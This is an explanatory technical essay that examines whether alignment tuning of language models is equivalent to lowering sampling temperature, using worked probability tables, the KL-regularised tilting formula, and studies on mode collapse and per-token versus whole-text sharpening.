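# Whether alignment tuning is equivalent to lowering sampling temperature

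## Temperature, alignment tuning and the claim that they are equivalent

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then train the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. This further training is called alignment tuning, and it produces the aligned models that most people use in chatbots.

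Aligned models give less varied answers than the base models they came from. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probabilities that small open models assign to each number when asked for a random integer between 1 and 30. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B spreads its answers fairly evenly, while the aligned version answers 17 almost every time.

Lowering the temperature, a setting in the software that draws text from a model, has a similar effect. This suggests that tuning acts as a lower temperature, in which case the aligned model would be a sharpened copy of its base and raising the temperature would undo the change. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) remarks in passing that tuning lowers a model's "effective temperature". *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay from the same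 year, argues that aligned models do not behave that way.

### Temperature and entropy

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

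Temperature, written T, enters before the softmax. The software divides every logit by T, so a token i with logit z_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities alone. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give an equivalent recipe: raise each original probability to the power 1/T, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1 again.

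Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. *Control the Temperature* (2025) describes it as the uncertainty in predicting the next token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when all tokens are equally likely.

Suppose the text so far is "My favourite colour is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "blue" with logit 2, "green" with logit 1, and "seven", which makes no sense here, with logit 0.

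| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| green | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| seven | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |
| entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.02 |

The highest possible entropy for three tokens is log 3, about 1.10, so at T = 2 the distribution is already close to even. The order of the tokens is the same in every column. Dividing the logits by a positive number cannot reorder them, so no temperature makes "green" more likely than "blue". At T = 1, "blue" is 2.7 times as likely as "green", and "green" is 2.7 times as likely as "seven". Both ratios are squared to 7.4 at T = 0.5 and fall to their square root, 1.6, at T = 2. Temperature is a very restricted kind of change because a single number sets all the ratios. Raising it therefore makes nonsense more likely along with neglected good answers, and "seven" goes from 9 per cent at T =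 1 to 19 per cent at T = 2.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens like "seven". Each has a tiny probability, but with so many of them, random sampling will sooner or later pick one, so people usually sample base models at temperatures below 1. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) describe how such errors accumulate. The model always continues genuine text in training, but in use it continues its own output, so one odd token becomes part of the context for the next. Entropy per token rises as the text grows longer, and they found that on ordinary prose it rises about as fast in large models as in small ones.

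Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, but it also reduces variety, and lowering it too far makes text repetitive. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) printed samples from a model of news text at several temperatures. At T = 2 the sentences were ungrammatical. At T = 1 they were grammatical but often incoherent, and at T = 0.7 they read well. At T = 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, it produced the same sentence about a company's share price each time. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes the same two failures, repetition at low entropy and gibberish at high entropy.

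Instruction tuning by itself seems to have some of the effect of cutting off the tail of the distribution. Cao and colleagues found that it reduces entropy but worsens the fit to human text, as cutting off the tail does, and that the largest tuned models end up with too little entropy. This is a good reason to take the temperature explanation seriously, but it falls well short of showing that tuning is the same as lowering the temperature.

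### What alignment tuning does

Supervised instruction tuning is usually the first step. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the base model to reproduce the answers. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the training loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the tokens of the answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step in training InstructGPT, an early aligned model from OpenAI, with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors. Lambert gives an example of what tuning as a whole changes. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web pages, while the tuned model Tülu 3 405B replies in two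 sentences and stops. The supervised loss does not limit the change to sharpening, because it raises the probability of whatever the demonstrators wrote, whether or not the base model already gave it a high probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements of answers in place of example answers. People rank several answers to the same prompt, between four and nine at a time in the work of Ouyang and colleagues. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings and gives each answer a numerical score. The language model then generates answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score applies to the whole answer, so the training signal is not specific to each token, as it is in supervised tuning.

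Left to itself, this procedure would push the model towards anything that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from an earlier stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the combined objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the model in training generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty, which *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) compares to an elastic band. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty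 helps keep answers diverse and prevent mode collapse, the concentration of output on a few high-reward answers. In their set-up and in that of Ouyang and colleagues, the reference is the model after supervised tuning, so even if the reinforcement-learning stage only sharpened a model, it would sharpen that one rather than the base model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of answers, one that people preferred (y_w) and one that they rejected (y_l), and minimises

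−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, training increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

Current recipes combine these stages and often add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The stage that narrows the output most appears to vary between models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step, across the tuning stages of the open OLMo 2 models. Supervised tuning cut it by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.9 and 25.6 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter model.

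### Four versions of the claim

"Tuning is equivalent to a lower temperature" can mean at least four things:

1. Tuning lowers entropy. On the same prompts, the aligned model's distribution is narrower than the base model's.
2. Some single temperature makes the base model's distribution match the aligned model's, for the next token in every context.
3. Both models lie on the same quality–diversity curve.
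4. Raising the aligned model's temperature gives back the base model's variety, with output about as good as the base model's.

The curve in version 3 comes from Caccia and colleagues, who used it to compare ordinary language models with text generators trained as generative adversarial networks. If one model writes better text at its default settings and another writes more varied text, the two are hard to compare because they may differ only in what Caccia and colleagues call their "implicit" temperatures. They therefore sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. If the two curves coincide, then by their reasoning the new model is "just reducing the entropy of the distribution". The adversarial generators turned out worse than the ordinary models along the whole curve. Version 3 applies the same test to alignment tuning.

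Version 2, exact matching, is the strongest of the four. Under it, the aligned model has the same next-token probabilities in every context as the base model at temperature τ, which are the base probabilities raised to the power 1/τ and rescaled. Sampling the aligned model at temperature s raises them to a further power 1/s, which gives the base model at temperature s × τ. Each setting of one model therefore matches some setting of the other, and the two curves coincide, as version 3 requires. Setting s = 1/τ recovers the base model itself, as version 4 requires. For example, if τ = 0.5, the aligned model would need to be sampled at T = 2. Version 1 also holds for each next token if τ is below 1. It nearly always should for whole texts too, although Mattei and Loureiro constructed a two-token model in which raising the temperature at each step lowers the entropy of the pair over part of the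 temperature range.

Version 1, lower entropy, can hold while the match, the common curve and the recovery all fail. Suppose tuning changes the table's base-model probabilities at T = 1 to 0.90 for "blue" and 0.05 each for "green" and "seven". Entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.39, but "green" and "seven" are now equally likely and remain so at every temperature. Returning "green" to its original 24.5 per cent requires a temperature of about 3.9, which also raises "seven" to 24.5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the base model. Raising the tuned model's temperature only until its entropy matches the base model's still produces "seven" about 15 per cent of the time.

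Versions 3 and 4 can also be true when version 2 is false. Suppose tuning gives "green" a probability of 0.867, "blue" 0.117 and "seven" 0.016. These are the base model's probabilities at T = 0.5 with the two colours swapped. Entropy and the share of sensible answers follow the same curve as before, and sampling the tuned model at T = 2 restores the base model's variety exactly. But no temperature turns one model into the other, because "blue" is the more likely colour in the base model and "green" in the tuned one, and changing the temperature doesn't change that order.

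A different observation would refute each version. Version 1 would be false if aligned models had as much entropy as their base models on the same prompts, but researchers find that they have less. Ansari compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models, and the tuned model had lower entropy in every pair.

One well-established change in the order of two tokens would be enough to rule out an exact match, and so would a need for different temperatures in different contexts. Ansari's results are evidence against a match, because the most likely number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, the base version gave its highest probability, 0.178, to 17, while the tuned version gave 0.993 to 15 and almost nothing to 17. Lowering the base model's temperature would have favoured 17 over 15 even if the tokeniser splits numbers into digits, since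 both numbers start with the same digit. However, these are small models and one kind of question, and the contexts were not quite identical, because the base models received worked examples and the tuned ones a chat prompt. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, reached a similar result using transcripts of psychological experiments on some 208,000 people. Tuned models predicted the participants' choices worse than base models did. If tuning had only made the models more deterministic, their top predictions would have stayed the same and been right at least as often. They were right less often, and Binz and colleagues conclude that determinism cannot be the sole cause.

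An exact match is a demanding standard, and a defender of the temperature explanation can still claim an approximate one. How close the match is has to be measured, and versions 3 and 4, which remain open after version 2 fails, also have to be tested by measurement. Version 3 fails if one model gives better output than the other at equal diversity when both are sampled over a range of temperatures. If the aligned model does better, tuning has added something that lowering the temperature cannot, and if the base model does better, tuning has lost something. Version 4 fails if, as the temperature is raised, the aligned model's output becomes nonsense before it regains its variety.

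The answer matters to anyone who needs many different outputs from an aligned model, such as a writer looking for story ideas, a researcher simulating survey respondents, or a developer who generates training data or samples many attempts at a hard problem. If version 2 held, they could recover the base model's variety by raising the temperature. If version 3 held but version 2 did not, neither model would offer a better trade-off between quality and variety, though their answers might differ. If only version 1 holds, raising the temperature is the wrong way to recover that variety. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this limit with a test in which models had to produce random draws in a valid form. Across seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5, Qwen3-0.6B never gave more than 9.5 per cent valid answers, because temperature cannot move probability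 to outputs that a model ranks low. Users who face this limit have to change the prompt, the decoding method or the training, or return to the base model.

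## Reweighting by reward compared with raising probabilities to a power

The reinforcement-learning stage maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This objective has an exact solution, so we can derive the distribution that training aims at and compare it with a low-temperature copy of the reference model without running a model. Reweighting the reference probabilities by reward is a different operation from raising them to a power, although a certain kind of reward makes the two the same.

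### The distribution that training aims at

Fix a prompt. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a whole text y, and r(y) the reward for that text. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all possible texts. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), taking −β outside the sums gives

−β Σ π(y) { log π(y) − log[π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }

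The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Writing Z π*(y) in place of the product turns the objective into

−β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π* and the divergence is zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result from this property alone, and notes that control theorists and reinforcement-learning researchers found the same formula before language-model researchers did. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution. The operation, called exponential tilting, multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the scaled reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

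Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward about each text, and π* is the posterior. They contrast this with training on reward alone, whose optimum puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring text, however varied the original model was. Their paper calls β a "temperature", which could be confused with sampling temperature. β divides the reward and leaves the reference log-probabilities unchanged, whereas a sampling temperature divides the model's logits.

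### Adding to log-probabilities and multiplying them

Taking logarithms makes the contrast with sharpening plain. Tilting adds a term to each log-probability:

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Raising each whole-text probability to a power k and rescaling, which produces what researchers call a power distribution, multiplies each log-probability by k instead, again up to a constant. Here k is 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to squaring. The constants cancel when two texts a and b are compared:

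- Tilting: new log-odds = reference log-odds + [r(a) − r(b)] / β
- Power: new log-odds = k × reference log-odds

The tilting line is a central proposition of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). It implies two differences between tilting and raising probabilities to a power. If two texts have equal rewards, tilting leaves their relative odds unchanged, while any power above 1 raises the odds in favor of the more likely one. If the less likely text has a sufficiently higher reward, tilting makes it the more likely one, which no positive temperature can do.

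Suppose a reference model can produce only three texts, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and β = 0.5. The weights of A and B grow by a factor of exp(1/0.5), about 7.39, to 3.69 and 2.22, while C stays at 0.20. Dividing each weight by the total, 6.11, gives the second row of the table.

| | A | B | C | entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
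| reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| tilted, rewards 1, 1, 0 and β = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| squared | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| tilted, rewards 0, 0, 2 and β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

A is 1.67 times as likely as B in the reference, and tilting leaves this ratio unchanged when the two have equal rewards. Squaring the probabilities raises it to 2.78. No single exponent can reproduce the tilted row, because the odds of A against B require an exponent of 1 and the odds of B against C require one of about 5.9. In the last row, the reward moves C from least likely to most likely.

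Entropy fell in all three cases, so an experimenter cannot determine which operation took place by measuring entropy (version 1 of the claim). Tilting can also raise entropy. For example, a reward of 0.5 for C alone, at β = 1, would raise it to 1.07, because the probability of C, the least likely text, would move closer to those of the others.

Tilting reverses the order of two outputs when the reward gap between them, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of their odds under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two rewarded regions. The region more likely under the reference model had a reward of 0.75 and the other had a reward of 1.0, so the formula predicted a crossover at a β of about 0.13. The simulated policy gave more probability to the first region at β = 0.15 and to the second at β = 0.10. Reversals like those Ansari found in models' choice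 of random numbers are therefore unsurprising under tilting, though other stages of tuning could also cause them.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that a temperature applied to whole texts preserves their order, while the ordinary token-by-token temperature may not. A reversal between two whole texts therefore rules out a power distribution, and a reversal between two next tokens in the same context rules out an ordinary sampling temperature. The equal-reward test requires knowing that two rewards are equal. This is easy on mathematics problems where every correct answer scores 1, but a learned reward model seldom gives two texts exactly the same score. Both tests also need more than two texts. With only two, any reweighting by reward that keeps their order is equivalent to raising their probabilities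 to some power, unless the reference model gives them equal probability, so a single yes-or-no question cannot distinguish the two operations.

By the same algebra, applying a temperature T to whole texts from a tilted model divides both parts of the log-probability by T, leaving log π_ref(y)/T + r(y)/(βT). Heating therefore weakens the reward but also flattens the reference, so in general it does not recover the reference. For example, if the model in the second row of the table is heated to T = 4, C returns to its original share of 0.20, but A and B end up at 0.42 and 0.37 instead of their original 0.50 and 0.30. If A and B are the good texts, the heated model gives good texts as often as the reference did, with slightly more variety. Version 2, the exact match, fails in this example. Version 3 also fails, but in the tuned model's favour, and version 4 still holds. The mathematics of tilting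 therefore does not imply that high temperatures are harmful. Any harm must come from the unlikely nonsense tokens that real sampling lets in, or from a reward that measures quality poorly.

### When tilting amounts to sharpening

Calling an aligned model "a tilted copy of its reference" excludes almost nothing unless the reward is measured independently. If a tuned model π can produce exactly the same texts as its reference π_ref, then π is the tilted optimum for the reward β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this way of expressing a reward in terms of the tuned model.

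A power distribution is one of the cases that this description includes. It arises exactly when the reward rises in a straight line with the reference log-probability. The simplest such reward is the log-probability itself: exp(log π_ref(y)/β) equals π_ref(y) to the power 1/β, and multiplying by the reference probability gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to 1". With β = 1 this is the squared row of the table. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, state the result in this form and call the reward a self-reward, since it requires no human judgement and no answer key. A close relative is older. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) proved that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the one with the highest average log-probability under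 a model is that model at some whole-text temperature.

Self-reward makes a model's likely texts even more likely, and whether this improves its answers depends on the model. Tomihari and Sato prove that the gain in true reward depends on the covariance between true reward and self-reward, which measures how far the more likely texts are also the better ones. If the likely texts are worse, this sharpening lowers quality. External reward doesn't have this limitation, because it can raise the probability of good texts that were unlikely under the original model.

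Most real rewards presumably lie between these extremes, partly independent of the reference probability and partly related to it. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, describe the whole range with one formula. Suppose the reward is r(y) + c log π_ref(y), where r is the independent part. Substituting it into the tilted optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

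They call this the "tempered and tilted" distribution and write it as p^α exp(βr), so that their β multiplies the reward and is the inverse of the β used here. An exponent of 1 leaves pure tilting, a constant r leaves pure sharpening, and an exponent of 0 removes the reference model's influence altogether. Several training objectives fall into the family:

| What training maximises | exponent on the reference | multiplier on r |
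|---|---|---|
| reward r with a KL penalty | 1 | 1/β |
| log π_ref with a KL penalty | 1 + 1/β | none |
| r + c log π_ref with a KL penalty | 1 + c/β | 1/β |
| r with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus of strength η | β/(β + η) | 1/(β + η) |

The last row comes from the appendix to GX-Chen and colleagues' paper. An entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability out, flattens the reference and weakens the reward by the same factor. Slocum and colleagues use this effect by splitting the KL penalty into its entropy and cross-entropy parts and giving the entropy part more weight. This amounts to training a model whose temperature has already been raised at the level of whole texts.

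In this family, an experimenter who knows r can calculate both the exponent and the multiplier from the log-odds between pairs of texts. If tuning only lowers the temperature, the multiplier is zero and the exponent is greater than 1. If the exponent were 3 and the multiplier substantial, for example, tuning would partly lower the temperature and partly make a change that no temperature could undo.

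### Why human preferences might sharpen a model

A reward related to the reference log-probability sounds artificial, but human raters may supply one without meaning to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that is familiar, fluent and predictable, and cite psychological research in support: people come to like what they have met often, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. A base model's log-probability is a reasonable measure of how typical a text is, so they model the reward as

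r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and α the strength of what they call typicality bias. This is the third row of the table with c = α, and the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. When a request has many equally useful answers, such as a request for a joke about coffee, r_true is constant across those answers and drops out. Their probabilities are then proportional to their reference probabilities raised to the power γ, so the model converges on the joke that was already most likely under the reference model. Of all the theoretical arguments, this one gives the temperature explanation the most support, particularly for creative tasks, where the loss of variety is most noticeable. However, it shows sharpening only over whole texts and only among equally good answers.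 When answers differ in quality, the reward still shifts probability toward the better ones.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from GLM 4.5 Base. Both estimates were statistically significant (p < 10⁻¹⁴).

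The estimate is good evidence that α is positive in these data, but it does not determine the size of γ. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give γ = 6.7, equivalent to a drastic cut in whole-text temperature to 0.15. But Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 200-token answer, correcting for this means dividing α by 200, which would give a γ of only about 1.03 at β = 0.1 and about 1.29 at β = 0.01. The helpfulness ratings may also be on a different scale from the reward in a training run. Depending on β and how α is scaled, typicality bias could account for nearly all of the narrowing or very little of it.

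"Bias" may not be the right word for the raters' preference for likely text. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation and relevance, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to the better-written one. Part of the measured α could then reflect real quality that the correctness rating missed. The exponent would be the same in that case, since the algebra does not depend on why raters prefer likely text, but correcting for the preference would make the answers worse. More data would not remove the effect under either interpretation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a perfectly estimated reward reproduces the preference for conventional answers along with everything else the raters like.

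### Weak penalties and equal rewards

Tilting alone can also narrow output, without any typicality bias. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two texts, a and b, that the reference model finds equally likely. At the optimum, the odds of a over b are exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). If a's reward is 0.1 higher and β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as b. A perfectly trained model would almost never show a user b, although it is nearly as good. They conclude that a weak penalty makes this collapse a correct solution to the problem developers set, so better optimisation would not prevent it.

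Slocum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting from raters' preferences. In the usual reward model, the reward gap between two answers is assumed to equal the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If 80 per cent of raters prefer one answer, those odds are 4 to 1. Dividing the gap by β = 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. If the reference model gave both answers equal probability, the tuned model would then give the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. Dividing by β therefore acts as a low temperature on the raters' preferences, while the reference probabilities keep an exponent of 1. Applying a higher temperature to the tuned model's probabilities for whole texts would soften this exaggerated majority, but it would also flatten the reference model's own preferences.

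*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which sounds like the opposite result. Because exp(r/β) is never zero, every text that the reference model can produce keeps some probability. Both results are correct, and the only difference is the definition of collapse. A text with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still possible, but it will almost certainly never be sampled, so the distribution has collapsed in practice.

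Reweighting by reward does not change the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards. In training on mathematics problems, correct answers typically all score 1. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the ratio also stays the same if the penalty measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which some popular algorithms may do by accident. Training to the optimum removes the wrong answers but keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, so any concentration among them, which can be heavy, comes from the reference. If a tuned model's correct answers are less varied than those of its reference, the theorem on equal rewards does not explain the loss.

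GX-Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep the odds they had in the reference model. But all but one of the ordinary runs, across a range of β values and random seeds, ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training. This resembles sharpening, and the formula for the optimum does not predict it. A run that settled on 2 would fit neither sharpening nor the formula, because it would have made the initially less likely of two equally rewarded answers the more likely one.

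The paper's remedy is to add a bonus to the reward for every answer above a quality threshold. The bonus exactly cancels the difference in reference probability, which sets the exponent on the reference to 0 among good answers. In many runs with this bonus, the model produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format.

### How far training follows the formula

The experiment with 1 and 2 illustrates that π* describes only what a perfect optimiser would reach. Real training is noisy and stops earlier. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes towards collapse by itself and that the KL penalty only opposes this push, so the outcome depends on careful tuning of β. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026)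 simulated a much simpler setting, a choice among 100 actions with two equally rewarded regions. The reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO kept both regions at every positive penalty they tried, but this result may not carry over to a language model.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues add that developers do not always use an explicit penalty and rarely train models to convergence. They still consider the formula a reasonable approximation, because a model that starts at the reference and stops training early stays close to it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. But stopping early only limits how far the model moves. It does not ensure that the model reaches the tilted distribution for some β, which the equal-reward test requires. A lecture accompanying the RLHF Book, *Regularization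 in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, accordingly restricts the tilting result to training with the penalty, which excludes some training on checkable problems.

Some methods have a different optimum. In the self-distillation that Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied, a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. The optimum still reweights the original distribution, but the weights depend on how much seeing the sample answer raises each text's probability, rather than on a reward. Answers that were already likely resemble the sample more often, so even perfect training can widen the odds between equally correct answers, which sharpens the distribution without any human raters.

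The formula alone does not relate the finished model to the base model, because the reference is often already tuned. Slocum and colleagues, for example, started from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Changes in log-odds add up across stages, so the finished model's log-odds equal the base model's log-odds, plus the change from supervised tuning, plus the reward gap divided by β. Each further stage of penalised reinforcement learning adds another reward term, and the combined effect of these stages is still a tilt.

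Supervised tuning is harder to analyze because no comparable formula exists for it. As Korbak and colleagues note, its loss measures divergence from the distribution of the training examples. The base model is only the starting point for training and does not appear in the loss. A supervised stage can therefore widen, narrow or reverse the odds between two equally good texts. An experimenter who finds such a change between a base model and a finished chatbot cannot attribute it to tilting or sharpening without also testing the model from just before reinforcement learning.

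## Sharpening each token compared with sharpening the whole text

The power distribution raises the probability of each whole text to a power, whereas ordinary decoding applies the temperature to one token at a time. People call both "lowering the temperature", but *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes the belief that they give the same result as a common misconception. Reinforcement learning rewards whole texts, so if it only sharpened a model, it might well sharpen whole texts. Comparing the tuned model with its base at a range of per-token temperatures would then test for the wrong operation.

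### One normalising constant or many

A model's probability for a text x of n tokens is the product of n next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1 … x_{n−1})

Sampling at temperature 1/k raises each factor to the power k and rescales it, dividing the t-th factor by a constant Z_t. The power distribution raises the whole product to the power k and divides only once, by the sum Z of p(x)^k over all possible texts:

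- Low-temperature sampling: p(x)^k / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n)
- Power distribution: p(x)^k / Z

The numerators are the same. Z is one number for all texts, but each Z_t depends on the words before it, so the product of the Z_t differs from text to text. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this difference to prove that the two distributions are the same only if that product is the same for every text the model can produce, a condition hardly any real model would meet.

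Z_t equals 1 when only one next token is possible, and it shrinks as the next-token distribution spreads out. Low-temperature sampling divides by Z_t at each token, so it gives texts that pass through contexts with many plausible continuations more probability than the power distribution does. In the terms of the previous section, low-temperature sampling is the power distribution tilted by a "reward" equal to the sum of −log Z_t over the text, which increases more at tokens that were harder to predict.

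*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that illustrates the difference. It samples from any distribution at T = 0.5 by drawing twice and keeping the result only if the two draws agree. An outcome with probability p is then kept with probability p², as T = 0.5 requires. Applying this procedure to whole texts samples from the power distribution with k = 2, while applying it to each token in turn gives ordinary sampling at T = 0.5. When two draws disagree, the whole-text procedure starts again from the first word, while the token procedure redraws only the current token. The whole-text procedure therefore heavily penalizes an opening that leads to many different continuations, because such a text rarely comes out the same twice, while the token procedure does not penalize it.

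### Training a model to have a whole-text temperature

Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, called the ordinary method "myopic" because it accounts for only the next token. In their example, a model choosing an action answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" with probability 0.3 each, and gives irrelevant answers with probability 0.1. A user might lower the temperature to get rid of the irrelevant answers. The table shows the result at T = 0.5, with the irrelevant answers treated as a single one-token text.

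| | original | T = 0.5 for each token | whole texts squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| tap cabinet | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| tap door | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| close door | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| irrelevant | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Sharpening each token and sharpening the whole text both suppress the irrelevant answers, but sharpening each token also makes "close door" half as likely as either of the other two actions, though all three began equal. For each action, per-token sharpening divides 0.3², or 0.09, by a normalizing constant for each word. The first word's constant is 0.46 for all three actions. The second word's constant is 1 after "close", because only one word can follow, and 0.5 after "tap", because two words are equally likely. Dividing by 0.5 instead of 1 makes each "tap" action twice as likely as "close door". As the temperature approaches zero, per-token sharpening reduces the probability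 of "close door" to zero, whereas whole-text sharpening gives each action a probability of a third.

Shih and colleagues then fine-tuned models to have a chosen whole-text temperature. Samples from the power distribution are hard to get, so they trained on ordinary text and weighted each example by p(x)^(1/T − 1), up to a constant, where p is the original model. When T is below 1, texts to which the original model assigns higher probability get more weight. These weights vary enormously between long texts, so they capped them and, for the language model GPT-2, computed them from only the next eight tokens. They also used a mild temperature of 0.95. With these choices, the result roughly approximates whole-text sharpening.

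Even so, the fine-tuned models behaved differently from the original model at a lower ordinary temperature. They balanced likelihood under the original model against repetition better than the original did at ordinary temperatures between 0.75 and 0.8, especially in the medium and large versions of GPT-2. Shih and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice analogy questions in which three of the four options began with the same word, to reproduce the problem with "tap". With the ordinary temperature at zero, fine-tuning raised the large model's accuracy from 29.0 to 31.7 per cent but lowered the small model's from 27.5 to 23.0 per cent.

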